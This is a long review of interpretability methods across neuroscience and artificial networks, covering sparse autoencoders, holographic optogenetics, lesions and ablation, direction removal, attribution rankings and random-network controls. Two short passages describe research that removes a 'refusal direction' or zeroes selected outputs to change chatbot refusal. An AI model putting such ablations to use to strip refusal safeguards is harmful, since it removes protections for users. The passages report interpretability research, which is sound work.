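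The theorem assumes as many units as variables, but superposition means having fewer units than variables, so the steps don't yet fit together completely. The earlier version acknowledges this gap. A sum also loses information about which features belong together. A blue triangle with a red square has the same four features as a red triangle with a blue square, so a purely additive code could not distinguish them.

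Other neuroscientists have fitted sparse autoencoders directly to recordings. In *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025) developed a method called DUNL, which separates each neuron's activity over time rather than the joint activity of many neurons at one moment. DUNL models a firing rate as a baseline plus a few short response shapes, or kernels. Each kernel can occur at several times and at different strengths, and these times and strengths form the sparse code. The encoder refines its estimates over many steps, as Olshausen and Field's program did. A later study of the mouse olfactory cortex, *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice*, used 100 steps.

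Tolooshams and colleagues tried DUNL on 40 dopamine neurons in mice that received rewards of between 0.1 and 20 microlitres, sometimes after an odour cue. They gave DUNL the times of the cue and the reward but not the reward's size, and specified one kernel for the cue and two for the reward. One reward kernel's strength hardly changed with reward size, while the other's rose steeply. They interpret the first kernel as a response to the event's salience and the second as a response to its value. The second kernel's strength tracked reward size better than the firing rate in a fixed time window did.

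The separation was less clean in calcium recordings from 56 dopamine neurons, where fluorescence fades slowly. The code was more informative there than the average activity in a fixed window only when the researchers combined all the reward kernels. Researchers also have to choose the number of kernels in advance, although they can compare choices on held-out data. Ba (2025), who helped develop DUNL, describes it in *Mechanistic Interpretability* as a convolutional sparse autoencoder and relates it to the sparse autoencoders used for language models. Ba asks whether the components that both kinds find are the true ones.

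Sparse codes from language models can also help interpret brain scans. Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, converted a model's dense word vectors into sparse concepts and used them to predict people's fMRI responses to stories. The predictions were as accurate as those from the dense vectors. Because each sparse dimension stood for one concept, the researchers could separate the overlapping cortical maps for time, space and number.

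### Different runs, different features

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model activations, changing only the random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. If the autoencoders had recovered the features that the network really uses, both runs should have found the same ones. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK autoencoders.

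*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives a partial answer, based on 96 training runs. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but the low-dimensional subspaces they spanned did. For example, one run might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another learns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). No direction in one run closely matches a direction in the other, yet both pairs span the same plane. The paper concludes that runs differ mainly in how they mix directions within shared subspaces. This agreement is informative because the subspaces are small; two sets of features that each spanned the whole layer would agree automatically. It is therefore safer to make claims about a group of unstable features than about any one of them.

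Weak encoders may also account for some of the differences between runs. Sparse codes are unique under suitable conditions, but *From superposition to sparse codes* reports a proof that a standard autoencoder's single-step encoder can't always find the best one. Encoders with an extra layer recovered known features better and produced more interpretable ones. Cui and colleagues prove that, in their model, a simple autoencoder has a unique solution that recovers every feature if the features are so rare that two are almost never active at once. Otherwise it tends to shrink or lose some features. Nobody knows how rare the features of a large language model are.

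### Features that split, merge or absorb one another

A larger autoencoder may divide one feature into several, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a punctuation feature in a small autoencoder might become separate features for commas, full stops and question marks in a larger one. Because researchers choose how many features the autoencoder has, they can't use that number to tell how many the network has.

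Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network has one direction for words that begin with S and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". When "short" appears, both are present in amount 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the autoencoder instead learns a single direction for "short" that includes the S direction, it can rebuild the same activations with one feature of strength √2, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The feature for words beginning with S then doesn't activate for "short". Its top examples still all begin with S, so only a test on many such words would reveal the gap. Barez and colleagues add that features can also collapse or duplicate one another if researchers set up the training poorly.

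The training objective causes absorption, so more data won't necessarily fix it. Matryoshka autoencoders change the objective by requiring the first few features to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on. A general feature among the first few has to cover its special cases, because the more specific features aren't available yet.

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that an objective based only on reconstruction cannot separate features that always occur together. A single combined feature reconstructs the activations just as well, so researchers need further assumptions or new data to tell the features apart.

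### What benchmarks have found

SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. Better scores on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably mean better results on practical tests. Matryoshka autoencoders scored slightly worse than others on the usual measures but separated features much better, and this advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder.

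In another 2025 comparison, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested whether probes work better when they use sparse features. Across 113 datasets, these probes did not consistently beat probes that used other methods, even when training examples were scarce or mislabelled. Sparse autoencoders may still help find features that nobody thought to label, since training a probe requires labels.

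With tens of thousands of features, some will match any label by chance. To filter these out, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gave each feature an artificial double that had the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label. A feature counted only if it helped a classifier clearly more than its double did. Of the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 129 passed when the label was the sentiment of film reviews, and about 10 per cent of those should be false discoveries. Many of the other 383 may encode things unrelated to sentiment, so Enkhbayar goes too far in describing that group as noise or spurious correlations.

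A 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues discuss, poses a more serious challenge. It found that autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values did almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Other researchers have obtained interpretable features from random networks. A high score on such evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the network uses.

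## Silencing and stimulating groups to test what they do

Stimulus searches, decoders and sparse autoencoders all rely on recorded activity, but a group can carry information that the rest of the system does not use. To test whether a group matters, researchers change its activity and measure the effect on behaviour or on the network's output.

Researchers silence or remove a group to test whether it is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. They stimulate the group to test whether it is sufficient, meaning that activating it produces the behaviour. Suppose a mouse licks whenever neuron A or neuron B fires. Stimulating either neuron makes the mouse lick, so each is sufficient. Silencing one has no effect as long as the other still fires, so neither is necessary. If the mouse licks only when both fire, each neuron is necessary and neither is sufficient.

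### Activating an ensemble with light

In optogenetics, researchers give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that light makes them fire. Ordinary light also activates many neighbouring cells. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation* (Hira and Isomura, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids this. The protein has to absorb two photons at almost the same time, which is likely only where a laser beam is most tightly focused. A hologram divides the beam among several chosen neurons, wherever they lie in the tissue.

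Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) used this method in the primary visual cortex of mice in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*. The mice had learned to lick when they saw moving stripes at one orientation (the "Go" stimulus) and not to lick for stripes at right angles to it. The researchers used calcium imaging to find an ensemble of about 14 neurons that responded reliably to the Go stimulus. They then used a statistical model of how the neurons' activity predicts that of other neurons to choose "pattern completion" neurons, which they expected to activate the rest of the ensemble.

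They scored the mice by subtracting the percentage of wrong licks from the percentage of correct ones.

| Contrast of the stripes | Neurons stimulated | Score without stimulation | Score with stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 to 13 outside the Go ensemble | 82% | 67% |
| Low | 2 pattern completion neurons | 58% | 83% |

At low contrast, the Go ensemble responded to 47 per cent of Go stimuli without stimulation and 92 per cent with it. Stimulating other members of the same ensemble instead produced responses to 48 per cent, so the effect depended on which neurons were stimulated.

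The researchers also stimulated two pattern completion neurons while the screen was blank. This activated the whole ensemble in only about 5 per cent of trials. In those trials the mice scored 71 per cent, compared with 18 per cent when only part of the ensemble became active. This is weaker evidence than the low-contrast result, because the researchers did not choose which trials would activate the whole ensemble. A mouse might have been more alert in some trials, which could have made both full activation and licking more likely.

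Carrillo-Reid and colleagues conclude that activating an ensemble can be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, but the evidence that it is necessary is weaker. When they stimulated unrelated neurons, the Go ensemble responded to only 4 per cent of Go stimuli, down from 88 per cent, yet the mice still scored 67 per cent. The mice could usually do the task without this ensemble, perhaps by relying on neurons outside the microscope's view. The stimulation could also have harmed performance in ways other than by disrupting the ensemble.

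A second team published a similar experiment in the same month. James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and their colleagues trained mice to lick for vertical bars but not for horizontal ones. According to Goldman's *Stanford team stimulates neurons to induce particular perceptions in mice's minds*, they recorded which neurons responded to each orientation, then stimulated those neurons with a laser without showing any bars. The mice licked when the researchers stimulated "vertical" neurons but not "horizontal" ones, so they were not just reacting to the laser. Stimulating about 20 neurons, and sometimes fewer, was enough. The science journalist Carl Zimmer reported that as few as two could work.

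Such a small number of neurons can have this effect because they activate others. The team's paper, *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, reports that stimulating a critical number of neurons with the same preferred orientation activated many related neurons. This happened even in mice that had not learned the task, although learning strengthened it. Activity spread more readily from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex to layer 5 than in the other direction. Smaller groups in layer 5 affected behaviour as much as larger groups in layers 2 and 3.

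Neither experiment shows what the mice saw. Anne Churchland, a neuroscientist not involved in Marshel's study, told Zimmer that a mouse can't report seeing a bar. She also asked whether stimulation made faint stripes clearer to the mice or made misleading signals less distracting.

### When stimulation is sufficient

The number of neurons that must be stimulated to affect behavior depends on the task and on the rest of the brain. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, researchers trained mice to report when neurons in a touch-processing part of the cortex were stimulated. Stimulating about 14 neurons was enough to improve detection. Hira and Isomura describe a study of motor cortex in which stimulating about 20 neurons that normally fire early in a movement could start the movement. Stimulating only about ten of them, or stimulating neurons that normally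 fire later, could not.

Selectivity is not a reliable guide to which neurons to stimulate. In another study that Hira and Isomura discuss, researchers stimulated 7 to 40 neurons in visual cortex while mice tried to detect an image. Choosing the neurons that responded most strongly to images gave no special advantage. The effect on behaviour depended on how much additional activity the stimulation caused in nearby neurons. In many studies, stimulating excitatory neurons has reduced the overall activity of surrounding neurons, probably because it also activates inhibitory cells.

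The same stimulation can improve detection in one situation and worsen it in another. In *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state*, researchers stimulated about 20 neurons that shared a preferred orientation while mice looked at stripes of that orientation. This improved detection at low contrast but worsened it at high contrast, and it had a reliable effect only when the mice were engaged in the task. A group can therefore be sufficient for a behaviour only under particular conditions.

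Researchers can also check whether stimulation produces natural patterns of activity. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, researchers trained a decoder on neurons' responses to striped patterns at four orientations. They then stimulated V1 neurons that preferred the same orientation while the screen showed no pattern, and the decoder could classify the resulting activity. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* reports a related test with illusory contours, which are edges that people see between shapes where none are drawn. When researchers used light to stimulate neurons that encode these contours, the neurons could set off pattern completion within V1.

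### Sudden silencing and permanent lesions

Silencing a brain region may disrupt a behaviour that the region does not control. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed this in zebra finches. The males learn a courtship song and repeat it with little variation. A region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another, HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing.

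When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. Injecting the drug slightly above Nif had no such effect. The researchers then destroyed Nif in other birds, which began singing again two days later with much the same songs as before. They had not sung in between, so they could not have relearned the song through practice.

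To see what happened during those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC on the same side. They analysed the four birds in which the lesion was nearly complete. Activity in HVC dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours. The first songs were partly degraded, and the patterns of HVC activity during them were unusual, but both were close to normal by the second day.

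Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC neurons had adapted to a steady input from Nif and needed time to adjust to its loss. In their simulation, HVC was a chain of neurons, each exciting the next. Without Nif's input, many neurons could not reach the threshold for firing, so the activity slowed or stopped partway. Letting the neurons adjust either their thresholds or the strength of their connections restored the activity, so the simulation doesn't show which mechanism real birds use.

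The researchers found the same pattern in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug disrupted the skill, but rats with permanent lesions there could still perform it when tested five to ten days later. One rat received both treatments and showed the same difference.

Sudden silencing can therefore exaggerate what a region does, while a permanent lesion can understate it because other parts of the brain may take over. In *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, Torok and colleagues used a toxin to disrupt neurons in HVC, a region that song depends on. The birds' songs deteriorated but recovered over more than 70 days.

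### Removing units from networks

Researchers usually ablate a hidden unit by setting its activation to zero for every input. The network's connections don't change afterwards unless someone retrains it, so ablation is more like suddenly silencing neurons than like a lesion from which an animal has had time to recover.

Zero can also be an unusual value for the unit. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 4.9 and 5.1, and it connects to a unit in the next layer with a weight of 2. Setting the activation to zero lowers the next unit's total input by about 10, although the first unit carried almost no information about the network's input. The next layer has adapted to a steady input, as HVC had. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the activation at its average, 5, which changes the total by at most 0.2. They can also replace the activation with one from a different input, but Hu and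 colleagues note that the results can depend on how researchers choose that input and measure the effect.

Ari Morcos, David Barrett and their colleagues deleted units from image-recognition networks to test whether selective units matter most. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) reports that units that responded to a single category, such as cats, were no more important than units whose responses were hard to interpret. When the researchers deleted progressively larger groups of units, networks that could classify new images withstood the deletions better than networks that had only memorised their training images.

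The team measured selectivity with an index that Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, also used:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other categories. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The index runs from 0 to 1 for ReLU units but is unsuitable for units with negative activations, because the denominator could be zero.

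Overall accuracy can hide what a unit does. Leavitt and Morcos describe a follow-up study by Bolei Zhou and colleagues, who measured accuracy for each category separately. Removing a selective unit lowered accuracy for particular categories, though not always for the one the unit preferred, and often raised it for others. With ten equally common categories, for example, a loss of 9 percentage points in one and a gain of 1 point in each of the others would leave overall accuracy unchanged.

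In 2020, David Bau and colleagues found a clearer role for interpretable units. In a network that recognised scenes, they identified the units that mattered most for a single category, such as ski resorts. When they removed several of these units at once, the network became much worse at recognising that category. Some of the units responded to things people could name, such as snow. In a network that generated pictures, turning off units associated with trees removed trees from the pictures. Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that single units are sometimes the right level for explaining a network.

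These results are compatible because the studies measured different effects. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity did not predict how much the whole network depends on it. Bau and colleagues chose units by their effect on one category and then measured the effect on that category. Choosing units this way makes a large effect less surprising, but the result still shows that some interpretable units matter. The kind of selectivity also matters. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study in which removing units with strong orientation selectivity did more harm than removing units with weak orientation selectivity. Results for language networks have been mixed. In one study, removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing others, but in another, removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" had no clear effect.

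### Training for or against selectivity

Ablation shows whether a trained network relies on its selective units, but not whether it had to develop them. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity of a network's units to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In ResNet20, a small network trained to sort photographs into ten categories, the penalty could reduce average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy on new images. Reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, changed accuracy by about 2 per cent. Raising selectivity above its usual level quickly ruined performance.

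The penalty might have only moved selectivity from single units to directions that combine several units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by comparing the networks' activations using a method that ignores rotations of the activations, and concluded that the penalty had reduced selectivity more generally. Selective units were therefore not necessary for good performance, and making units more selective was not enough to produce it.

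The units may still have carried information about categories. The index uses average activations, and each "unit" in this study was a whole channel, averaged over all positions in the image. A channel could respond to cats and dogs in different places but have the same average for both. As Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge, a unit with a little information about many categories would also get a low score.

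### Decoding and ablation pick different groups

In *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022), Hayne, Suresh and colleagues compared linear probing with ablation in four image-recognition networks. For each category and layer, they divided the units into 16 groups of equal size based on how much more strongly each unit responded to the category than to other images, and on its average activation. They fitted a linear probe to each group and then ablated the group to see how far the correct category fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

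The probes worked best on groups that responded either much more or much less strongly to the category than to other images. Ablating the groups that responded less strongly had no effect on the network's ability to identify the category. Ablating units that were both selective for the category and highly active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, removing such a group lowered the correct answer's rank by almost 300 places for pictures of bookcases. For pictures of juncos, a kind of bird, the drop did not exceed 60 places in any layer.

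Hayne and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the earlier disagreement, because studies that ranked units by selectivity alone mixed highly active units, which mattered, with less active ones, which did not. Part of the result also follows from how ablation works. A unit's effect on the next layer is its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights, so setting an activation to zero makes little difference if it was already close to zero. Removing a unit that is silent for cats therefore can't do much harm to the recognition of cats. The unit might still prevent the network from mistaking dogs for cats, but the researchers would have missed this because they measured the damage only on images of the chosen category.

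Two models can also predict a brain region's activity equally well while relying on units with different functions. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle predicted the average response of one person's face area from a layer of AlexNet, using either a weighted sum of all the units or only positive weights that favoured a small number of units. The two models' predictions for new images were about equally accurate. The researchers then ablated the 1 per cent of units with the largest weights in each model and measured how much AlexNet's accuracy fell for each of 1,000 categories. The two sets of losses had a correlation of only 0.149. Several of the categories worst affected for the model with few, positive weights had images that contained faces, such as people playing trombones, while those for the other model included container ships and poles. This was a small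 demonstration with one person's data.

### Removing a direction

In a distributed code, ablating a single unit is a clumsy way to remove information, because it damages everything the unit helps to represent without fully removing any of it. Researchers can instead remove the activity along one direction. If h is a layer's activation vector and d is a direction of length 1, the altered vector is

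h′ = h − (h·d)d

The formula subtracts the activity along d, which is h·d. The activity left along d is h′·d = h·d − (h·d)(d·d) = 0, because d·d is 1. Activity at right angles to d stays the same.

For example, suppose two units represent animal with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and colour with the direction (0.8, −0.6). An input with animal at strength 2 and colour at strength 1 gives the activations (2, 1). The table shows how much of each feature remains after different ablations.

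| Ablation | Activations | Animal | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| First unit | (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Second unit | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Animal direction | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |

Only the last ablation removes animal and leaves colour intact. The same formula covers deleting a single unit, since a unit is also a direction. As with single units, researchers can set the activity along d to its average m instead of zero, by adding md to the result. They can also add a chosen amount of d to the activations, the counterpart of stimulation, to test whether the direction is sufficient to change the output.

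Removing a direction is less precise when features are in superposition. In the drawing exercise with three colours, red had the direction (1, 0) and green had (−1/2, √3/2). Removing the red direction from pure green leaves (0, √3/2), and its dot product with the green direction falls from 1 to 3/4. Any harm might therefore come from the partial loss of green. Information about red may also remain along other directions, which researchers can check by fitting a new probe after the ablation.

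Chatbots can learn to refuse harmful requests. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, describe earlier work that traced this refusal to a single direction and stopped it by removing that direction. Other researchers have since found several independent directions for refusal, or a single unit that is sufficient for it. More than one of these findings can be right, because showing that one direction or unit can control refusal doesn't rule out others.

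### Compensation after ablation

The rest of a network can offset the effect of an ablation even though its connections stay the same. In this invented example, unit A's activation is 1, unit B's is max(0, 1 − A), and the output is A + B. Setting A to 0 raises B from 0 to 1, so the output stays at 1.

| Ablated | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
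| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose unit A normally supplies the whole output and suppresses unit B, which could supply the same output. Ablating A releases B, which takes over completely, and ablating B alone changes nothing because A is still active. Someone who ablated one unit at a time would therefore conclude that neither mattered. Only ablating both reveals their role, but testing every pair would take far more work than testing each unit, since a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs.

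Something similar happens in language models. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 research on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. When researchers ablated a head, later parts of the model partly compensated for the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs. The measured effect of an ablation therefore combines what the head does with how the rest of the model responds to losing it.

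Brains also have backups. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a region of the mouse's motor cortex, found in both hemispheres, that is active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced it in one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced it in both, the pattern did not recover before it was time to move. Either side could therefore preserve the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would have shown that the plan could survive, but not where the brain stored it.

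### Stable rankings that pick the wrong units

Large language models have too many units to ablate one by one, so researchers often use quicker methods to estimate which ones matter. They may trust a method more if it gives similar rankings when repeated with different amounts of text. Eswar and colleagues tested whether this consistency is a sign of a good ranking in several language models. They used each method to rank individual outputs of the models' attention and feedforward layers, then set the lowest-ranked 30 per cent to zero. If the ranking is good, the model should still work fairly well.

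They measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 100, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Stability is the rank correlation between the ranking based on 8 text samples and the ranking based on 128.

| Ranking method | Stability | Perplexity after ablation |
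|---|---|---|
| Size of weights and inputs (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average size of activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Integrated gradients and relevance propagation combined | 0.945 | 66 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

Integrated gradients estimates how much each part contributed to the model's output by adding up derivatives along a path between two inputs. Relevance propagation estimates the same thing by tracing the output backwards through the layers. The two most stable methods did far worse. They left the model with a perplexity higher than its vocabulary size of roughly 128,000 tokens, so it predicted text less well than if it had given every token equal probability. Their rankings were consistent but put many important outputs among the least important.

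Some methods may do well mainly because they choose the right layers. Eswar and colleagues ablated random outputs, taking the same number from each layer as relevance propagation had. This gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 for relevance propagation itself. The same control for integrated gradients gave 1,301, much worse than the 98 for integrated gradients itself, so that method also identified which outputs within a layer mattered.

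The researchers then looked for outputs connected with refusal by comparing harmful and harmless requests. When they set the outputs selected by integrated gradients or relevance propagation to zero, chatbots refused requests involving hate and crime but still answered most harmless ones. Zeroing random outputs from the same layers did not have this effect, and zeroing those selected by the most stable ranking method reduced refusals. Because removing outputs produced refusals, the experiment tested whether the ablation was sufficient for refusal, not whether the outputs were necessary for it. The two successful methods also selected largely different outputs, so neither set can be the only one that controls refusal.

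A common objection to all such tests is that removing parts of a network puts it into states it never encountered in training, and that these unfamiliar states may cause the damage. Eswar and colleagues reply that they compared ablations of equal size and that random ablations did not produce the same differences. The chatbots also continued to perform well on other tasks, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the refusals. The reply is weaker for the perplexity results, because zeroing a large output changes the next layer's input more than zeroing a small one, even when the same number of outputs is ablated.

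## Checking the methods on known systems and untrained networks

Nobody knows in advance what a brain area or a hidden layer encodes, so a plausible answer from these methods is hard to check. But researchers can test a method on a system that people designed and understand, to see whether it recovers the design. They can also run it on a network with random connections, which has learned nothing, to see whether it still produces a finding.

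### A microprocessor as the test animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and other early computers. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so a computer could simulate each one. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation, treating the games as three behaviours and the transistors as neurons.

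For the lesion experiment, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that the lesion stopped | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

No transistor on the chip is there for a particular game, although the usual reasoning would label some of the 186 as "Donkey Kong transistors". Transistors form circuits for general operations, such as adding two numbers. If Donkey Kong were the only game that needed a certain operation while starting up, the transistors for that operation would look specific to Donkey Kong.

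Jonas and Kording also counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, although the ones they show have no direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arose because the game passes through stages that differ in both brightness and transistor activity. Correlations were no more helpful. Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet the joint activity patterns of 64 transistors differed greatly from what independent transistors would produce. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in neurons and taken it as a clue to how neurons interact.

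Dimensionality reduction came closest to success. Jonas and Kording described the activity of all the transistors as a sum of six patterns and compared the patterns with 25 known signals inside the chip. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one tracked whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. The method therefore found real signals in the population, but it didn't show that the chip fetches instructions, decodes them and carries them out. They also chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable result, and this choice is harder to make well when nobody knows how the system works.

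One objection is that processors differ from brains. Jonas and Kording agree that neurons have far more inputs and work with much more parallelism, and that brains evolved while chips were designed. But they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and a complete recording. The objection is stronger against the lesion results, because a chip has little redundancy, so lesions of single transistors may reveal little about codes spread over many neurons. The finding that tuning curves can mislead applies better to brains, because an animal's task also has stages that change many things at once.

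Another reply is that the tests were naive, which Jonas and Kording intended. A careful experimenter would have made the chip repeat a single operation, and would have guessed that it had an adder and looked for it. Jonas and Kording accept that both would have helped, but say that experiments on brains can rarely isolate one computation. The study is therefore good evidence that standard methods and unlimited data are not enough on their own, but much weaker evidence against using those methods to test a specific hypothesis.

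### Artificial networks as a testing ground

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposed artificial neural networks as a more brain-like test system. Their hidden units combine weighted inputs, as neurons do, and researchers can observe and alter every unit. Lindsay also sees an advantage in nobody knowing how a trained network works, because people who know the answer can steer an analysis towards it without noticing. With no known answer to compare against, researchers test a tool by using its findings to predict the result of a new experiment on the network.

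Demixed principal component analysis (demixed PCA) looks for directions along which activity depends on only one property of the task. Lindsay illustrates it with an invented example in which a network classifies handwritten digits in images with different types of noise, and two units each respond to both the digit and the noise.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 + unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
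| 3 with speckles | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 with blur | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| 8 with speckles | −1 | −3 | −4 | 2 |
| 8 with blur | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |

In each unit, the digit accounts for 80 per cent of the variance and the noise for 20 per cent. The sum depends only on the digit and the difference only on the noise, so these two directions are fully demixed. Ordinary PCA does not use the labels, so it may return directions that mix the digit and the noise.

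Lindsay grades the outcome of such a test on four levels. At the lowest level, the results are null or uninterpretable, for example because every component still mixes digit and noise. At the second, they offer some intuition but are too vague to act on. At the third, they suggest a specific experiment. For example, if the components separate cleanly, researchers can rebuild the layer's activity without the noise components, and they would expect the network to classify digits better. At the highest level, researchers run the experiment and confirm the prediction.

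Lindsay planned this test but did not run it. A failed prediction would also be hard to interpret. If the noise already had no effect on later layers, removing it would change nothing, even if demixed PCA had separated it correctly. Lindsay recommends choosing the tools and networks beforehand and publishing every result, since otherwise readers see only the tools' successes.

Lindsay argued for such tests again in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, a paper with David Bau of Northeastern University that calls them "much-needed". Lindsay's team has also tested one of the oldest tools, single-unit selectivity. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, the team found units in an image network that responded only to certain objects. The team then traced the flow of information and found that these units played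 no part in the network's overall ability to identify objects.

Lesions gave a clearer result in another experiment that The Transmitter describes. Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained one network to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some units harmed its recognition of either faces or objects, but not both. Unlike the three video games, these two tasks gave the researchers separate abilities to measure.

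In other tests, researchers train a network to compute features they have chosen. *Representation biases* (2025) describes small networks trained to output both an easy, linear property of the input and a hard, nonlinear one. The easy property accounted for much more of the variance in the hidden units, so methods that treat variance as a measure of importance, including PCA, regression and representational similarity analysis (RSA), favour it.

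A small calculation shows how badly this can distort RSA. Suppose activity along one direction is +3 or −3 depending on the easy property, and activity along a perpendicular direction is +1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The easy property then accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. We can compare this network with two others, one encoding only the easy property and one encoding only the hard property, by using the distances between each network's responses to the four possible inputs.

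| Compared with a network that encodes | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Only the easy property | 0.998 |
| Only the hard property | −0.44 |

Each of the other two networks shares exactly one of the two properties with the original, yet one looks almost identical to it and the other looks unrelated or worse. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) also speculates that brains may have the same bias. If so, a model could explain most of the variance in a recording and still miss the most interesting signals.

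Neuroscientists often take a good match between a network and a brain recording as support for the network as a model of the brain. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) asked how much we can infer from such a match about the brain's actual computation. Researchers can check this in a simulated animal because its mechanisms are known. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish and scores each fitted model on how well it predicts activity, including under a new kind of stimulus. It separately scores whether the model recovers how the simulated neurons influence one another.

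### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and a standard analysis found voxels in the fish that seemed to respond. If an analysis tests 10,000 voxels and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false positive, about ten will seem to respond even when none do.

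*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on artificial networks has this problem and a deeper one. It demonstrates the simpler problem with BERT, an early language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. Without correction for the number of tests, some principal components of the activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. A linear probe also detected sentiment more often than chance.

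The correction deals with the correlations, but the probe's success may be genuine. Even a random network gives each word its own consistent pattern of activity, so a probe can learn which patterns go with praise. In this respect a random network is unlike a dead fish, because it does carry information about what it receives. The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones instead of with chance:

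p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 random networks, it is about 0.0099.

The paper ran this test on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third task used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors that enter the first layer already explained about 45 per cent of the variance, and they still explained about 38 per cent after passing through random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random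 ones, so training had added something, but comparing them only with chance would have overstated the layers' contribution, because much of the information was already in the word vectors.

A negative result in this test means only that the probe gave no good evidence that training the layers had made sentiment easier to read, so BERT may still encode sentiment.

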